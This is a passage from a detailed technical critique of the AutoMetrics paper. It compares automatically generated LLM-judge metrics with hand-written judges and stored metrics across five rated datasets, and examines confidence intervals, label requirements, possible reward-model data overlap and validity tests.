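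This method evaluates all the weights together, so giving weight to two metrics that measure the same thing helps only if it raises tau. Winata and colleagues report that it often drops one of two closely related metrics, such as ROUGE and its variant ROUGE-L. One-component PLS would give both about the same weight.

The second way uses XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Trees can represent rules that a weighted sum can't, such as counting word overlap only when the text is also fluent. To reduce the number of metrics, Winata and colleagues train the model, remove the least important metric and train again. After a set number of rounds, they keep the version that did best in cross-validation, which tests a model on labelled examples left out of its training. Unlike the ranking in AutoMetrics, this procedure recalculates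 the importance of the remaining metrics after each removal. The final model is harder to interpret than a list of weights.

More elaborate weighting doesn't always do better than a plain average. In Winata and colleagues' tests on translation, a plain average of the metrics had an overall correlation of 0.824 with human ratings, against 0.819 for optimised weights and 0.825 for XGBoost. Weighting made more difference for summaries when they left out the metrics based on language models, with a tau of 0.151 for the plain average, 0.174 for optimised weights and 0.210 for XGBoost. Weighting probably helps most when the collection contains many weak metrics. For question answering, optimising over only the five metrics with the highest correlations gave about the same overall result as using all of them. Changing n in AutoMetrics also made little difference.

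But flexible methods generally need more labels. Winata and colleagues tuned their combinations on 510 rated summaries and about 150,000 rated translations, and even their smallest dataset had 90 examples. With 37 travel plans, XGBoost could easily learn rules that fit only those plans. Besides the lack of suitable metrics, that may be one reason the XGBoost version of MetaMetrics does poorly as a baseline in Ryan and colleagues' experiments.

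## How generated metrics compare with hand-written judges

Ryan and colleagues compare AutoMetrics with five other methods, including MetaMetrics, in their main experiment. The most important comparison is with the hand-written judge, because a developer can set one up in minutes without any rated outputs. If AutoMetrics doesn't clearly beat that judge, collecting ratings and running the extra computation are hard to justify.

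### The five tasks

The experiment uses one kind of human label from each of five datasets:

| Task | Dataset | Rated outputs | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | SimpEval | 360 | Quality, 1–100 |
| Chatbot replies | HelpSteer2 | 20,324 | Helpfulness, five-point scale |
| Product descriptions | EvalGen | 100 | Good or bad |
| Code edits | RealHumanEval | 5,204 | Accepted or rejected |
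| Travel plans | CoGym | 72 | Satisfaction with the plan, 1–5 |

Maddela, Dou and colleagues (2022) introduced SimpEval in *LENS*, along with the metric of the same name. They picked 60 long sentences that had only just appeared on Wikipedia, so that language models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Each sentence has six simplifications. People wrote two, GPT-3.5 wrote two and smaller models wrote two. Three raters scored each simplification.

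The chatbot replies come from *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which contains two replies to each of 10,681 prompts. Most of the prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The code edits have only a record of whether a programmer accepted the suggestion, with no ratings.

Ryan and colleagues call the first two tasks "in-distribution" because MetricBank contains metrics designed for them, such as LENS for simplified sentences and the reward models for chat. The other three are closer to what a developer with a new task faces. Two of those three also have very small datasets. At most 43 product descriptions and 35 travel plans remain for validation and testing combined after the training examples are set aside.

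### The baselines

Three of the baselines don't use a backbone model. The first is the best stored metric, which Ryan and colleagues find by running every metric in the bank that the task allows and picking the one with the highest tau on validation data. The second, MetaMetrics, uses XGBoost to combine its own list of metrics. The third is ModernBERT-large, fine-tuned for three passes over the training data in batches of 16. With 37 travel plans, that is at most nine updates, so the model had little chance to learn.

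The other two use the backbone model as a judge. One is the hand-written judge, and the other is DnA-Eval, in which the model also writes the criteria. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *DnA-Eval*, modelled it on the rubrics that teachers use for marking. It works in four steps:

1. The model reads the request, but not the response, and proposes criteria for it (three, in this experiment).
2. It gives each criterion a percentage weight.
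3. It scores the response on each criterion in a separate call, because scores given in the same call tend to influence one another.
4. Ordinary software adds up the weighted scores, since language models can get the arithmetic wrong.

The final score is

f = Σⱼ wⱼ Sⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of a criterion and Sⱼ the score on it. Suppose that for a cheap trip to Hong Kong the model gives cost a weight of 50%, realism 30% and local detail 20%. A plan that scores 1, 4 and 5 on these gets 0.5 + 1.2 + 1.0 = 2.7.

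DnA-Eval needs no human labels, so its results show how much a judge gains just from splitting the question up. Splitting usually helped in Li and colleagues' own tests. On one set of 80 questions, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences 59.1% of the time with DnA-Eval and 42.4% when it scored responses directly. On another set, counting ties, DnA-Eval lowered GPT-4's agreement from 67.8% to 65.3%.

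Ryan and colleagues rank responses to different requests with a method that Li and colleagues built to compare two responses to the same request. The method sets separate criteria and weights for each request, so a score of 4 for a plan for a weekend in Hong Kong may not indicate the same quality as a 4 for a plan for three weeks in the Maldives. AutoMetrics applies the same criteria to every plan, which probably gives it an advantage in this experiment.

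### The results

The next three tables give Kendall's tau with the human labels, with 95% confidence intervals over five runs. The first covers the baselines that don't use a backbone model:

| Task | Best stored metric | MetaMetrics | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.246 ± 0.00 | 0.127 ± 0.01 | 0.076 ± 0.08 |
| Chatbot replies | 0.327 ± 0.00 | 0.204 ± 0.00 | 0.039 ± 0.03 |
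| Product descriptions | 0.193 ± 0.00 | −0.214 ± 0.01 | 0.054 ± 0.05 |
| Code edits | 0.138 ± 0.00 | 0.025 ± 0.01 | 0.049 ± 0.06 |
| Travel plans | 0.074 ± 0.00 | −0.119 ± 0.02 | 0.223 ± 0.20 |

With GPT-4o-mini as the backbone model:

| Task | Hand-written judge | DnA-Eval | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.272 ± 0.02 | 0.234 ± 0.03 | 0.321 ± 0.04 |
| Chatbot replies | 0.259 ± 0.01 | 0.255 ± 0.02 | 0.324 ± 0.01 |
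| Product descriptions | 0.161 ± 0.14 | 0.174 ± 0.16 | 0.334 ± 0.06 |
| Code edits | 0.069 ± 0.01 | 0.152 ± 0.01 | 0.160 ± 0.00 |
| Travel plans | 0.199 ± 0.13 | 0.185 ± 0.10 | −0.034 ± 0.17 |

With Qwen3-32B:

| Task | Hand-written judge | DnA-Eval | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.294 ± 0.04 | 0.042 ± 0.04 | 0.316 ± 0.02 |
| Chatbot replies | 0.334 ± 0.02 | 0.260 ± 0.02 | 0.342 ± 0.01 |
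| Product descriptions | 0.272 ± 0.13 | 0.232 ± 0.19 | 0.382 ± 0.05 |
| Code edits | 0.025 ± 0.01 | 0.071 ± 0.15 | 0.145 ± 0.00 |
| Travel plans | 0.276 ± 0.19 | 0.353 ± 0.25 | 0.365 ± 0.08 |

With Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics has the highest average on every task, but the second-best method varies by task. On code edits, AutoMetrics beats the best metric in the bank by only 0.007. On travel plans, DnA-Eval comes within 0.012 of AutoMetrics without using any labels.

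With GPT-4o-mini, AutoMetrics is best on three of the five tasks. On chatbot replies, the best stored metric is slightly ahead, scoring 0.327 to AutoMetrics' 0.324. On travel plans, AutoMetrics fails completely, and only MetaMetrics does worse. Ryan and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they call their system the best option "regardless of dataset or underlying model". They are more careful in their table caption, where they claim first place on all five tasks only for Qwen3-32B.

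The cause of the failure on travel plans is unclear. The single-criterion judges that GPT-4o-mini wrote for this task did well individually, with an average tau of 0.450 on validation data. Perhaps 37 ratings were too few for the regression to select good metrics, or the few test plans were unusual. The validation results would have given a developer no reason to expect the final metric to rank plans slightly worse than chance.

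### How solid the lead is

Many of the intervals overlap, including those for product descriptions, where AutoMetrics' interval with Qwen3-32B is 0.33 to 0.43 and the hand-written judge's is 0.14 to 0.40. Intervals can overlap even when the difference is real, so it is better to calculate an interval for the gain itself. If the runs are independent, its half-width is roughly the square root of the sum of the squares of the two half-widths. For product descriptions that is √(0.05² + 0.13²) = 0.14, which is larger than the gain of 0.11.

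| Task | Judge's instructions | Gain with Qwen3-32B | Gain with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | Detailed scale and examples | 0.022 ± 0.04 | 0.049 ± 0.04 |
| Chatbot replies | Detailed scale | 0.008 ± 0.02 | 0.065 ± 0.01 |
| Product descriptions | One question | 0.110 ± 0.14 | 0.173 ± 0.15 |
| Code edits | One question | 0.120 ± 0.01 | 0.091 ± 0.01 |
| Travel plans | Names of the five scores | 0.089 ± 0.21 | −0.233 ± 0.21 |

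With Qwen3-32B, only the gain on code edits is clearly larger than its interval. The results with GPT-4o-mini are stronger evidence that AutoMetrics beats the hand-written judge, since all four gains exceed their intervals, two of them narrowly. But the loss on travel plans also exceeds its interval.

Ryan and colleagues report that AutoMetrics beats all baselines by more than the 95% confidence interval, except on chatbot replies and travel plans. The claim holds for Qwen3-32B if the interval is AutoMetrics' own. On simplified sentences, for example, AutoMetrics leads by 0.022, which is more than its own interval of ±0.02 but less than the judge's ±0.04.

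All these intervals also leave out an important source of error. They describe how much the result changes when the same experiment runs again, and say nothing about how much it would change with different test outputs. The best stored metric has an interval of ±0.00 on travel plans because it gives the same scores every time, but nobody could know its tau that precisely from a few dozen plans. For a useless metric and n outputs without ties, tau varies around zero with a standard deviation of

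√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))).

Even if the test set included all 35 remaining travel plans, the standard error would be 0.12, giving a 95% range of about ±0.23. Every method is tested on the same plans, but only part of this error cancels in a comparison, so the true intervals for the gains on the two small datasets must be wider than the ones in the table.

The printed examples also make the system look a little better than it does on average. Ryan and colleagues show one finished set of metrics for each of the five tasks, with its tau, and every set comes from a run that beat the average in the main results. For travel plans, the printed run has a tau of 0.430, against an average of 0.365.

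### The 33.4% claim

The best-known number from the paper is an improvement of "up to 33.4%" over LLM judges, which also appears in Ryan and colleagues' documentation for the toolkit and in American Express's article. According to the paper, this is the improvement on product descriptions over the closest baseline, the hand-written judge.

That figure doesn't follow from the published results. With Qwen3-32B the improvement is (0.382 − 0.272) / 0.272, or 40%. With GPT-4o-mini it is 107% over the hand-written judge and 73% over the best stored metric, the closest baseline. The figure may come from an earlier version of the results, or someone may have mistaken a score for an improvement, since it matches AutoMetrics' tau of 0.334 on product descriptions with GPT-4o-mini.

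"Up to" is also wrong, because tau rises from 0.025 to 0.145 on code edits, an improvement of 480%. That percentage is so large only because the judge's tau was close to zero. Percentage changes in tau are generally a poor measure, and the absolute gains in the table above are more informative. On chatbot replies, for example, a gain of 0.008 means that AutoMetrics orders about four more pairs in every thousand correctly, ignoring ties.

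### What the judges were asked

The instructions for the hand-written judges vary widely in how much scoring guidance they include. For simplified sentences, they describe scores of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 in terms of simplicity, fluency and meaning, allow scores in between, and explain the scores of three example sentences. For chatbot replies, they describe each of the five scores separately. The top score requires a reply "completely aligned with the spirit" of the request, and the second-lowest is for a reply that is still usable in a small way.

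By contrast, the judges for code edits and product descriptions get a single question, and the one for travel plans gets a bare satisfaction scale.

With Qwen3-32B, the gains are 0.022 and 0.008 on the two tasks with detailed instructions, and range from 0.089 to 0.120 on the other three. AutoMetrics probably helps mostly by making up for missing instructions, so it adds little when someone has already written good ones. The pattern is weaker with GPT-4o-mini, where the gain on chatbot replies is not far below the gain on code edits.

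Five tasks can't settle this, because the two with detailed instructions are also the ones for which the bank has specialised metrics, and neither has yes-or-no labels. Still, Ryan and colleagues chose the raters' instructions as a strong baseline, reasoning that these had guided the ratings. That is a fair account of the scale for simplified sentences, but "Is this response good (1) or bad (0)?" seems to offer raters no real guidance.

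For the product descriptions, the prompt that generated them would also have given a developer a much better starting point than that question. It asks for search engine optimisation, an active voice, the product's features and benefits, and a call to action. Most of the criteria that AutoMetrics discovered for this task are on that list or close to it, and a developer could have copied the list into a judge's prompt without rating any descriptions.

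The generated judges received the original prompt along with the description, and the one-line judge probably did too, so it may have had the same list of requirements but no instruction to check them one by one. If so, copying the requirements into the judge's own prompt might help less than one would expect.

### What a fair test would need

For a fair comparison, AutoMetrics should be tested against a judge whose prompt a competent person has spent an hour or two working on. That person should be able to read the same rated examples that AutoMetrics uses and test drafts on them, but should never see the test data. Several people should each write a prompt, since prompts vary a lot in quality.

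Shankar and colleagues' test of EvalGen on product descriptions comes fairly close to this. EvalGen's four assertions, based on criteria that people had edited, caught 73% of the bad descriptions and wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. With yes-or-no verdicts and labels, those rates give a tau-b of about 0.34, which is closer to AutoMetrics' 0.382 than to the one-line judge's 0.272. The comparison is loose, because EvalGen's figure covers all 100 descriptions and its criteria came from the graders' own team. But it suggests that a modest amount of human work would close a good part of the gap between the one-line judge and AutoMetrics.

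Ryan and colleagues' own generators provide another rough substitute. Two of them, the examples-based judge and MIPROv2, use the labels to improve a single judge's prompt. These are the results with Qwen3-32B on validation data:

| Task | Examples in the prompt | MIPROv2 | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.216 | 0.243 | 0.275 |
| Chatbot replies | 0.293 | 0.309 | 0.387 |
| Product descriptions | 0.145 | 0.216 | 0.474 |
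| Code edits | 0.091 | 0.153 | 0.152 |
| Travel plans | 0.558 | 0.518 | 0.329 |

AutoMetrics does much better than the single judges on chatbot replies and product descriptions, though the judges' figures for product descriptions come from one of the two duplicated rows and may belong to the medical task. On code edits, MIPROv2 alone does just as well as AutoMetrics. On travel plans, both single judges do far better than AutoMetrics, even though it had judges of both kinds among its candidates. Mixing them with weaker metrics seems to have made the result worse.

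A fair test should also give both sides the same number of judge calls. AutoMetrics averages five metrics, while the hand-written judge uses one call. When Qwen3-32B was asked the same question about what seem to be the same travel plans, tau varied from run to run, with an interval of ±0.19. Averaging five answers from the hand-written judge would cancel some of that noise and probably raise its tau without any new criteria. Until someone tries this, it is unclear how much of AutoMetrics' advantage comes from better criteria and how much from averaging more calls.

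Finally, the test sets need to be larger. For large n, the standard deviation above is about 0.67/√n. If half of the error cancels because both methods score the same outputs, the gap between them has about the same standard deviation. A gap of 0.11 then exceeds the usual 5% threshold when

n ≈ (1.96 × 0.67 / 0.11)² ≈ 140,

and a test with a good chance of detecting it needs about twice as many. Product descriptions had fewer than 43.

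### Why the correlations are low

The highest tau in the main results is 0.382, well below the maximum of 1. If there were no ties, a metric with that tau would put 69 of every 100 pairs in the right order. The shortfall comes partly from the metrics and partly from noise in people's ratings, which no metric can predict.

The ratings are noisiest for simplified sentences. Maddela and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.32, compared with 0.70 for an earlier collection of simplifications. They attribute the low agreement partly to GPT-3.5, whose simplifications were nearly as good as people's and therefore hard to rank.

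That figure gives a rough ceiling for any metric. Suppose that the scores of any two raters correlate at 0.32 and that the label is the average of three raters. The reliability of that average is

3 × 0.32 / (1 + 2 × 0.32) = 0.585.

A metric that measured true quality perfectly would have a correlation of √0.585, or 0.765, with the label. For normally distributed scores, a correlation of r corresponds to a tau of (2/π) arcsin r, or about 0.55 here.

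It is even more useful to ask how well a fourth human rater would do. That person's scores would correlate with the average of the other three at

0.32 / √(0.32 + 0.68/3) = 0.43,

for a tau of about 0.28. AutoMetrics reached 0.316 and the hand-written judge 0.294 with Qwen3-32B. So on this task both predict the ratings about as well as another person would, and their low scores are mostly a result of raters disagreeing with one another.

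LENS, the metric that Maddela and colleagues trained for this task on 12,000 earlier ratings, scored 0.331, compared with 0.316 for AutoMetrics. But they calculated the LENS score using only pairs of simplifications whose ratings differed by more than five points and whose order all three raters agreed on. AutoMetrics presumably had to rank the less clear-cut pairs as well, so its result is probably better.

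Noise is a much weaker excuse for chatbot replies. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of replies that one rater scores i and another scores j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if their scores were unrelated. Because the differences are squared, a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 0 and 1. For helpfulness, kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines and removed unreliable raters, and to 0.791 after they dropped the replies on which raters still disagreed widely. In total, they discarded about half the annotations.

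The final figure overstates agreement, since only the three ratings that agreed best were kept and the hardest cases were thrown out. If we treat kappa as the correlation between two raters, the same calculation as before gives a fourth rater a tau of 0.39 at the initial level of agreement and 0.65 at the final one. AutoMetrics' 0.342 is below both, so there is room for a better metric here.

For the other three tasks, this calculation would require several labels for each output. The labels for code edits are likely to be very noisy, because a programmer can reject a good suggestion after deciding to write something else.

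Yes-or-no labels lower the highest possible correlation in another way. Ryan and colleagues don't explain how they treat ties, but if they used Kendall's tau-b, the limit for a metric that never gives two outputs the same score is the square root of the share of pairs with different labels. About half of all pairs of product descriptions contain one good and one bad description, so the limit is √0.5, or 0.71. If programmers accepted one edit in five, the limit for code edits would be √0.32, or 0.57.

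A judge that answers only 0 or 1 doesn't have this limit, because its ties match those in the labels. This puts AutoMetrics at a disadvantage on product descriptions. Its tau of 0.382 would mean that it ranks a good description above a bad one about 77% of the time. The hand-written judge's 0.272 would correspond to about 64%, counting ties as half right and assuming it calls about half of the descriptions good. If so, the gap between the two is larger than their tau values suggest, though it is still uncertain.

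### Stronger models

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B are small by current standards. A stronger model could shift the comparison towards generated metrics, because it would write better criteria, or towards hand-written judges, because it would need less help to recognise a good travel plan.

The hand-written judge did better with Qwen3-32B than with the experiment's other model on four of the five tasks, and on three of them it improved by more than AutoMetrics did. AutoMetrics' lead shrank from 0.049 to 0.022 on simplified sentences, from 0.065 to 0.008 on chatbot replies and from 0.173 to 0.110 on product descriptions. Its lead grew on code edits, where the judge got worse, and on travel plans, where AutoMetrics recovered from its failure with the other model. If those three tasks where the lead shrank are typical, better models may make the hand-written judge harder to beat, especially when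 its instructions are good.

Better models may still be unreliable on criteria that depend on facts. *Learning to Judge* (2026) reports that language models reliably write sensible criteria and apply them consistently, but score less reliably when a task depends on factual knowledge. GPT-4o agreed with other judges more than Llama did, and its criteria worked better across models. One of the five metrics AutoMetrics chose for travel plans checks whether an itinerary is realistic in time and distance. A judge without accurate travel times can't apply that criterion well, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

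## How many examples are needed and what the stored metrics add

Unlike a hand-written judge, AutoMetrics needs enough rated outputs to write criteria and fit its regression. To find out how many, Ryan and colleagues trained it on 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 labels from SimpEval, and on up to 640 from HelpSteer2 (chatbot replies) and RealHumanEval (code edits). At each size, they ran it several times with generated metrics only and several times with the full bank, and measured tau on the full test set.

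Tau levelled off at about 80 labels on all three datasets, with or without the bank. With fewer labels, the results varied widely from run to run, which Ryan and colleagues attribute mostly to fitting a regression on so few examples. Their plot extends down to a tau of −0.2, presumably because some of the runs with the fewest labels ranked outputs worse than chance.

The figure of about 80 examples is rough because the experiment doubled the number of examples each time and tested nothing between 40 and 80 or between 80 and 160. The experiment also leaves out the product descriptions and travel plans, which are too few to test this way but are closest to what a developer with a new product would have.

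It makes sense that tau levels off early. The regression gives its chosen metrics nearly equal weights, so extra labels mostly help it choose which metrics to keep. The standard error of a correlation is roughly 0.23 with 20 labels, 0.11 with 80 and 0.04 with 640. With 80 labels, the regression can usually tell a judge with a correlation of 0.4 from a useless one, and more precision rarely changes the top five. Extra labels also don't produce more criteria, because AutoMetrics writes 17 metrics by default regardless of how much data it has. Ryan and colleagues accept that a more sophisticated method might keep improving with more data.

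Performance can level off as examples are added and still be low. In the main results, AutoMetrics scored only 0.145 on code edits with Qwen3-32B, which means it put about 57 pairs in 100 in the right order, ignoring ties. That dataset has 5,204 labels, so a shortage of labels is unlikely to be the reason.

The 80 labels are also only for training. A team with fewer than 100 labels, the number Ryan and colleagues advertise, would have fewer than 20 left to test the finished metric. Collecting more labels may be cheap. Each written reason in DesignPref cost about 44 cents, so 80 labels at that rate would cost about $35. Labels for travel plans may cost more, because a plan takes longer to read than a pair of designs.

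### With and without the bank

In a second experiment, Ryan and colleagues gave the regression stored metrics only, generated metrics only, or both. They used Qwen3-32B and kept the usual limits of 30 retrieved metrics and five selected ones. These are the taus on development data, with 95% confidence intervals over five runs:

| Task | Stored only | Generated only | Both | Change from adding the bank |
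|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.238 ± 0.04 | 0.276 ± 0.03 | 0.275 ± 0.02 | −0.001 |
| Chatbot replies | 0.376 ± 0.00 | 0.308 ± 0.01 | 0.387 ± 0.00 | +0.079 |
| Product descriptions | 0.389 ± 0.00 | 0.503 ± 0.03 | 0.474 ± 0.03 | −0.029 |
| Code edits | 0.155 ± 0.00 | 0.132 ± 0.00 | 0.152 ± 0.01 | +0.020 |
| Travel plans | 0.258 ± 0.00 | 0.433 ± 0.04 | 0.329 ± 0.02 | −0.104 |

The bank clearly helps with chatbot replies and hurts with travel plans, at least on these development sets. The loss on product descriptions is within the variation between runs.

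Using both stored and generated metrics beat using either kind alone only on chatbot replies. Ryan and colleagues point out that the combination ranked first or second on every task, but this is weak evidence in its favor, because there were only three options and a mixture will often score between its two components. Averaged over the five tasks, tau was 0.283 for stored metrics, 0.330 for generated metrics and 0.323 for both, so using only generated metrics worked slightly better than using both.

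On the two tasks where the bank helped, the stored metrics alone performed about as well as the stored and generated metrics together. Adding generated metrics raised tau by just 0.011 on chatbot replies and lowered it by 0.003 on code edits. A developer who already has a suitable reward model may therefore gain very little from generating metrics.

The result for simplified sentences is more surprising, because the bank contains LENS and SALSA, two metrics designed for that task. But generated metrics alone already reach 0.276, about the score expected of another human rater, so the ratings may be too noisy for a better metric to score higher.

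### What the reward models had already learned

The gain on chatbot replies may be partly due to the reward models' training data. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) describes a collection of about 82,000 preference pairs, 7,221 of them from HelpSteer2. In each HelpSteer2 pair, the preferred reply is the one people rated more helpful, and helpfulness is also what AutoMetrics has to predict here.

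GRM, the small reward model with 3 billion parameters, and INF-ORM, the largest model in the bank, were both trained on a later version of this collection. According to Hugging Face's *INF Outcome Reward Model*, INF-ORM's developers also had GPT-4o estimate how much better the preferred reply in each pair was. The later version is "decontaminated", which usually means that examples overlapping with a benchmark were removed. That benchmark was probably the reward-model leaderboard, so the HelpSteer2 pairs may well have stayed in.

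If they did, the reward models may have trained on some of the replies that Ryan and colleagues used for testing, and 0.079 would overstate what the bank adds for a new chatbot. The effect could be small, since HelpSteer2 makes up less than 9% of the original collection. The collection also has 8,193 pairs on coding and debugging, which may be why reward models meant for chat also help with code edits.

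### Why small datasets run without the bank

The bank lowered tau on two tasks, travel plans and product descriptions, which have the smallest training sets (37 and 57 labels). Ryan and colleagues attribute the drop to chance matches, which they think are more likely with stored metrics than with generated ones on new tasks.

The code edits test this explanation more directly, because the task stays the same and only the number of labels changes. Generated metrics alone did better than the full bank with 10 or 20 labels, but worse with more than 80. This supports the explanation, although it is a single task and individual runs vary widely with only 10 or 20 labels.

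Ryan and colleagues therefore made generated metrics the default for anyone with fewer than 80 training labels. Their documentation for the toolkit gives the limit as 100 rows. The two limits would agree if the software used 80% of the rows for training, but they may just be different rules.

AutoMetrics does not use the bank of existing metrics when examples are scarcest, which makes it much easier to set up. The basic installation needs only Python and access to a language model, while the full bank can also require Java, a graphics card and many extra packages.

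The rule would have raised the average tau on the five tasks above from 0.323, the result of always using the bank, to 0.350. But Ryan and colleagues chose the rule after seeing those results, so it needs a test on other small datasets.

Leaving out the bank probably helps because the remaining candidates are better and have to pass the sign filter. Having fewer candidates is not the main reason, since with 37 labels, cutting 30 independent useless metrics to 17 lowers the typical largest correlation arising by chance only from 0.38 to 0.34.

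The size of the loss on travel plans is very uncertain. A single metric, apparently a stored one, reached 0.356 on the development plans, but the best stored metric scored only 0.074 on the test plans. Because scores can differ that much between two small sets of plans, a difference of 0.104 on one of them is weak evidence. Even with the bank turned off, the score of 0.433 is below what the examples-based judge achieved alone.

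A limit based only on the number of labels is also too simple. Someone with 50 rated chatbot replies would probably want a reward model among the candidates, because they have good reason to expect one to work. For an unfamiliar task, 200 labels may not be enough if they cover only a few different cases. Ryan and colleagues did not use the bank for τ-bench, even though it had 200 labels.

### What the regression selected

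Ryan and colleagues also counted the metrics that AutoMetrics selected in the 25 Qwen3-32B runs behind their main results. Of the 125 metrics, 103 were generated and 22 came from the bank. The table compares these counts with the number of candidates that the default settings would produce over 25 runs:

| Kind of metric | Selected | Candidates | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-criterion judge | 67 | 250 | 27% |
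| Rubric judge | 16 | 125 | 13% |
| Examples-based judge | 10 | 25 | 40% |
| Prompt-optimised judge | 10 | 25 | 40% |
| GRM reward model | 10 | at most 25 | at least 40% |
| INF-ORM reward model | 10 | at most 25 | at least 40% |
| ParaScoreFree | 2 | at most 25 | at least 8% |

Single-criterion judges were selected most often, largely because AutoMetrics generates so many of them. An individual examples-based or prompt-optimised judge was more likely to be selected. Rubric judges were the least likely of the generated metrics to be selected, at about half the rate of single-criterion judges, so once again the extra step of describing five scores seems to add little.

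Each of the two reward models appears ten times, possibly because AutoMetrics selected both in all five runs on chatbot replies and all five on code edits. The example lists that Ryan and colleagues print fit this explanation, since they include both models for those two tasks and neither for product descriptions or travel plans.

Ryan and colleagues don't say whether the bank was off for the two small tasks, which is the default for tasks that small. If it was, ten of the 25 runs had no stored metrics to choose from, and the fair count is 22 out of 75, or 29%, instead of 22 out of 125, or 18%. On chatbot replies and code edits, the reward models would account for 20 of the 50 selections. However, the paper's pipeline diagram shows a travel-planning example with the bank on, and INF-ORM is one of the example's final five metrics.

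Generated metrics may dominate partly because of the default, so the figure of 103 out of 125 is weaker evidence against stored metrics than it appears.

### Whether a smaller bank would do

Based on these counts, Ryan and colleagues think a few reward models and other model-based metrics could replace most of the bank. AutoMetrics never chose 45 of the 48 stored metrics. A smaller bank would be easier to install and maintain, and would leave much less to search.

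It might be possible to cut the set of stored metrics further. GRM and INF-ORM were trained on versions of the same data, so their scores probably overlap, but INF-ORM needs over 20 times as much graphics memory. In the printed run on code edits, GRM has 24% of the total weight and INF-ORM has 22%. On chatbot replies, GRM has 19% and INF-ORM has 23%. Testing AutoMetrics with GRM as the only stored metric would show whether INF-ORM is worth the extra memory.

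The case for a smaller bank is strong for tasks like these five, but much weaker for translation or summarisation, which the count doesn't cover and which many of the stored metrics were designed for. The 29 metrics that need a reference answer could run only on simplified sentences, in five of the 25 runs. This evidence doesn't justify discarding those metrics for a team that translates documents and has reference translations.

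Another possibility is that the bank needs different metrics rather than fewer. It has none that check whether an itinerary fits a budget or allows enough time between cities, and a tested metric for either might work better than a judge that AutoMetrics generates from 37 ratings. But a metric designed for a task doesn't necessarily add anything to the generated ones. The regression selected neither LENS nor SALSA, even on the task they were designed for.

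Records of past use could help more, because they would give the regression information that a small set of labels can't. Suppose that a metric's correlation with human ratings averaged 0.3 on similar past tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.1. On the new task, 37 labels give a correlation of 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.17. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its squared uncertainty gives

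(0.3/0.1² + 0.5/0.17²) / (1/0.1² + 1/0.17²) ≈ 0.35.

A metric that averaged zero on past tasks, with the same spread, but reached 0.38 on the new labels by luck would get an estimate of only 0.10, because past results have about three-quarters of the weight in this calculation. With 640 labels they would have about 14%, because more labels make the new result more precise.

A bank with such records would be most useful to developers with the fewest labels, but AutoMetrics currently turns the bank off for them. Ryan and colleagues have so far suggested such records only for the search, and MetricBank's cards don't contain them.

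## Tests beyond correlation: altered outputs and system optimisation

The main evidence for AutoMetrics is its agreement with human labels, but Ryan and colleagues also tested whether scores fall when an output gets worse and whether a generated metric can guide improvements to an AI agent.

### Three kinds of validity

A metric is valid if it measures what its user thinks it measures. Ryan and colleagues take three kinds of validity from research on psychological and educational tests:

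| Kind | Question | Evidence for AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Do the criteria represent what the developer wants to measure? | The final report and the judges' written reasoning |
| Criterion validity | Do the scores agree with an outside standard? | Kendall's tau with human labels |
| Construct validity | Do the scores capture an abstract quality that nobody can observe directly? | Scores for altered outputs |

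Content validity is hard to express as a number, so a person has to read the report. An expert would probably notice at once, for example, that none of the five metrics for travel plans is about the budget.

Criterion validity depends on which outputs people happened to rate. Suppose that most of the satisfied users in a sample of 37 travel plans were going to Japan, because one keen group of testers all wanted to go there. A judge that rewards Japanese food would match the ratings well, and it would also match held-out ratings from the same testers. Held-out ratings can reveal a match that arose by chance, but not one caused by a coincidence that affects the whole dataset.

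Guarding against chance also requires labels. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) divides a team's human labels among building candidate judges, fitting the combination and choosing between the candidates. Choosing requires more labels as the number of candidates grows. AutoMetrics uses one training set for all three tasks.

To assess construct validity, Ryan and colleagues use an idea that psychologists published in 1959. A good measure should change with the quality it is meant to capture and stay the same when anything else changes. They score the first property as sensitivity and the second as stability.

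### Sensitivity and stability

Both numbers compare the score of an original output with the score of an altered version:

Sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[s_worse,ᵢ < s_orig,ᵢ]

Stability = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ |s_orig,ᵢ − s_same,ᵢ|

N is the number of outputs, and all scores are normalised. The bracket in the first formula counts 1 if the worse version scored lower than the original and 0 otherwise, so sensitivity is the share of damaged outputs that the metric marks down. Stability starts at 1 and loses the average change in score between an original and a version of equal quality. Suppose a metric gives three travel plans these scores:

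| Plan | Original | Worse version | Equal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The worse version scored lower for A and C but tied on B, which counts as a miss, so sensitivity is 2/3, or 0.67. The scores of the equal versions moved by 0.05, 0 and 0.15, an average of 0.067, so stability is 0.93.

Neither sensitivity nor stability is very informative without the other. Sensitivity does not depend on the size of a drop in score, while stability depends only on the size of the changes. A metric that gives nearly every output the same score will therefore look stable, and one that never changes its score has a perfect stability of 1 but a sensitivity of 0.

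### Making the altered versions

To make worse versions of outputs, a language model first generates one to three general strategies for lowering a given quality, such as helpfulness, based on the task and some example outputs. It writes no examples at this stage. It then applies each strategy to a particular output, with an instruction to make the damage either subtle or obvious.

Ryan and colleagues describe making equal-quality versions with a fixed set of hand-crafted changes, such as rephrasing, reordering and swapping in synonyms. But they list these in the prompt only as examples, so the language model chooses the change. They also tell the model to return the original if any change would reduce the quality.

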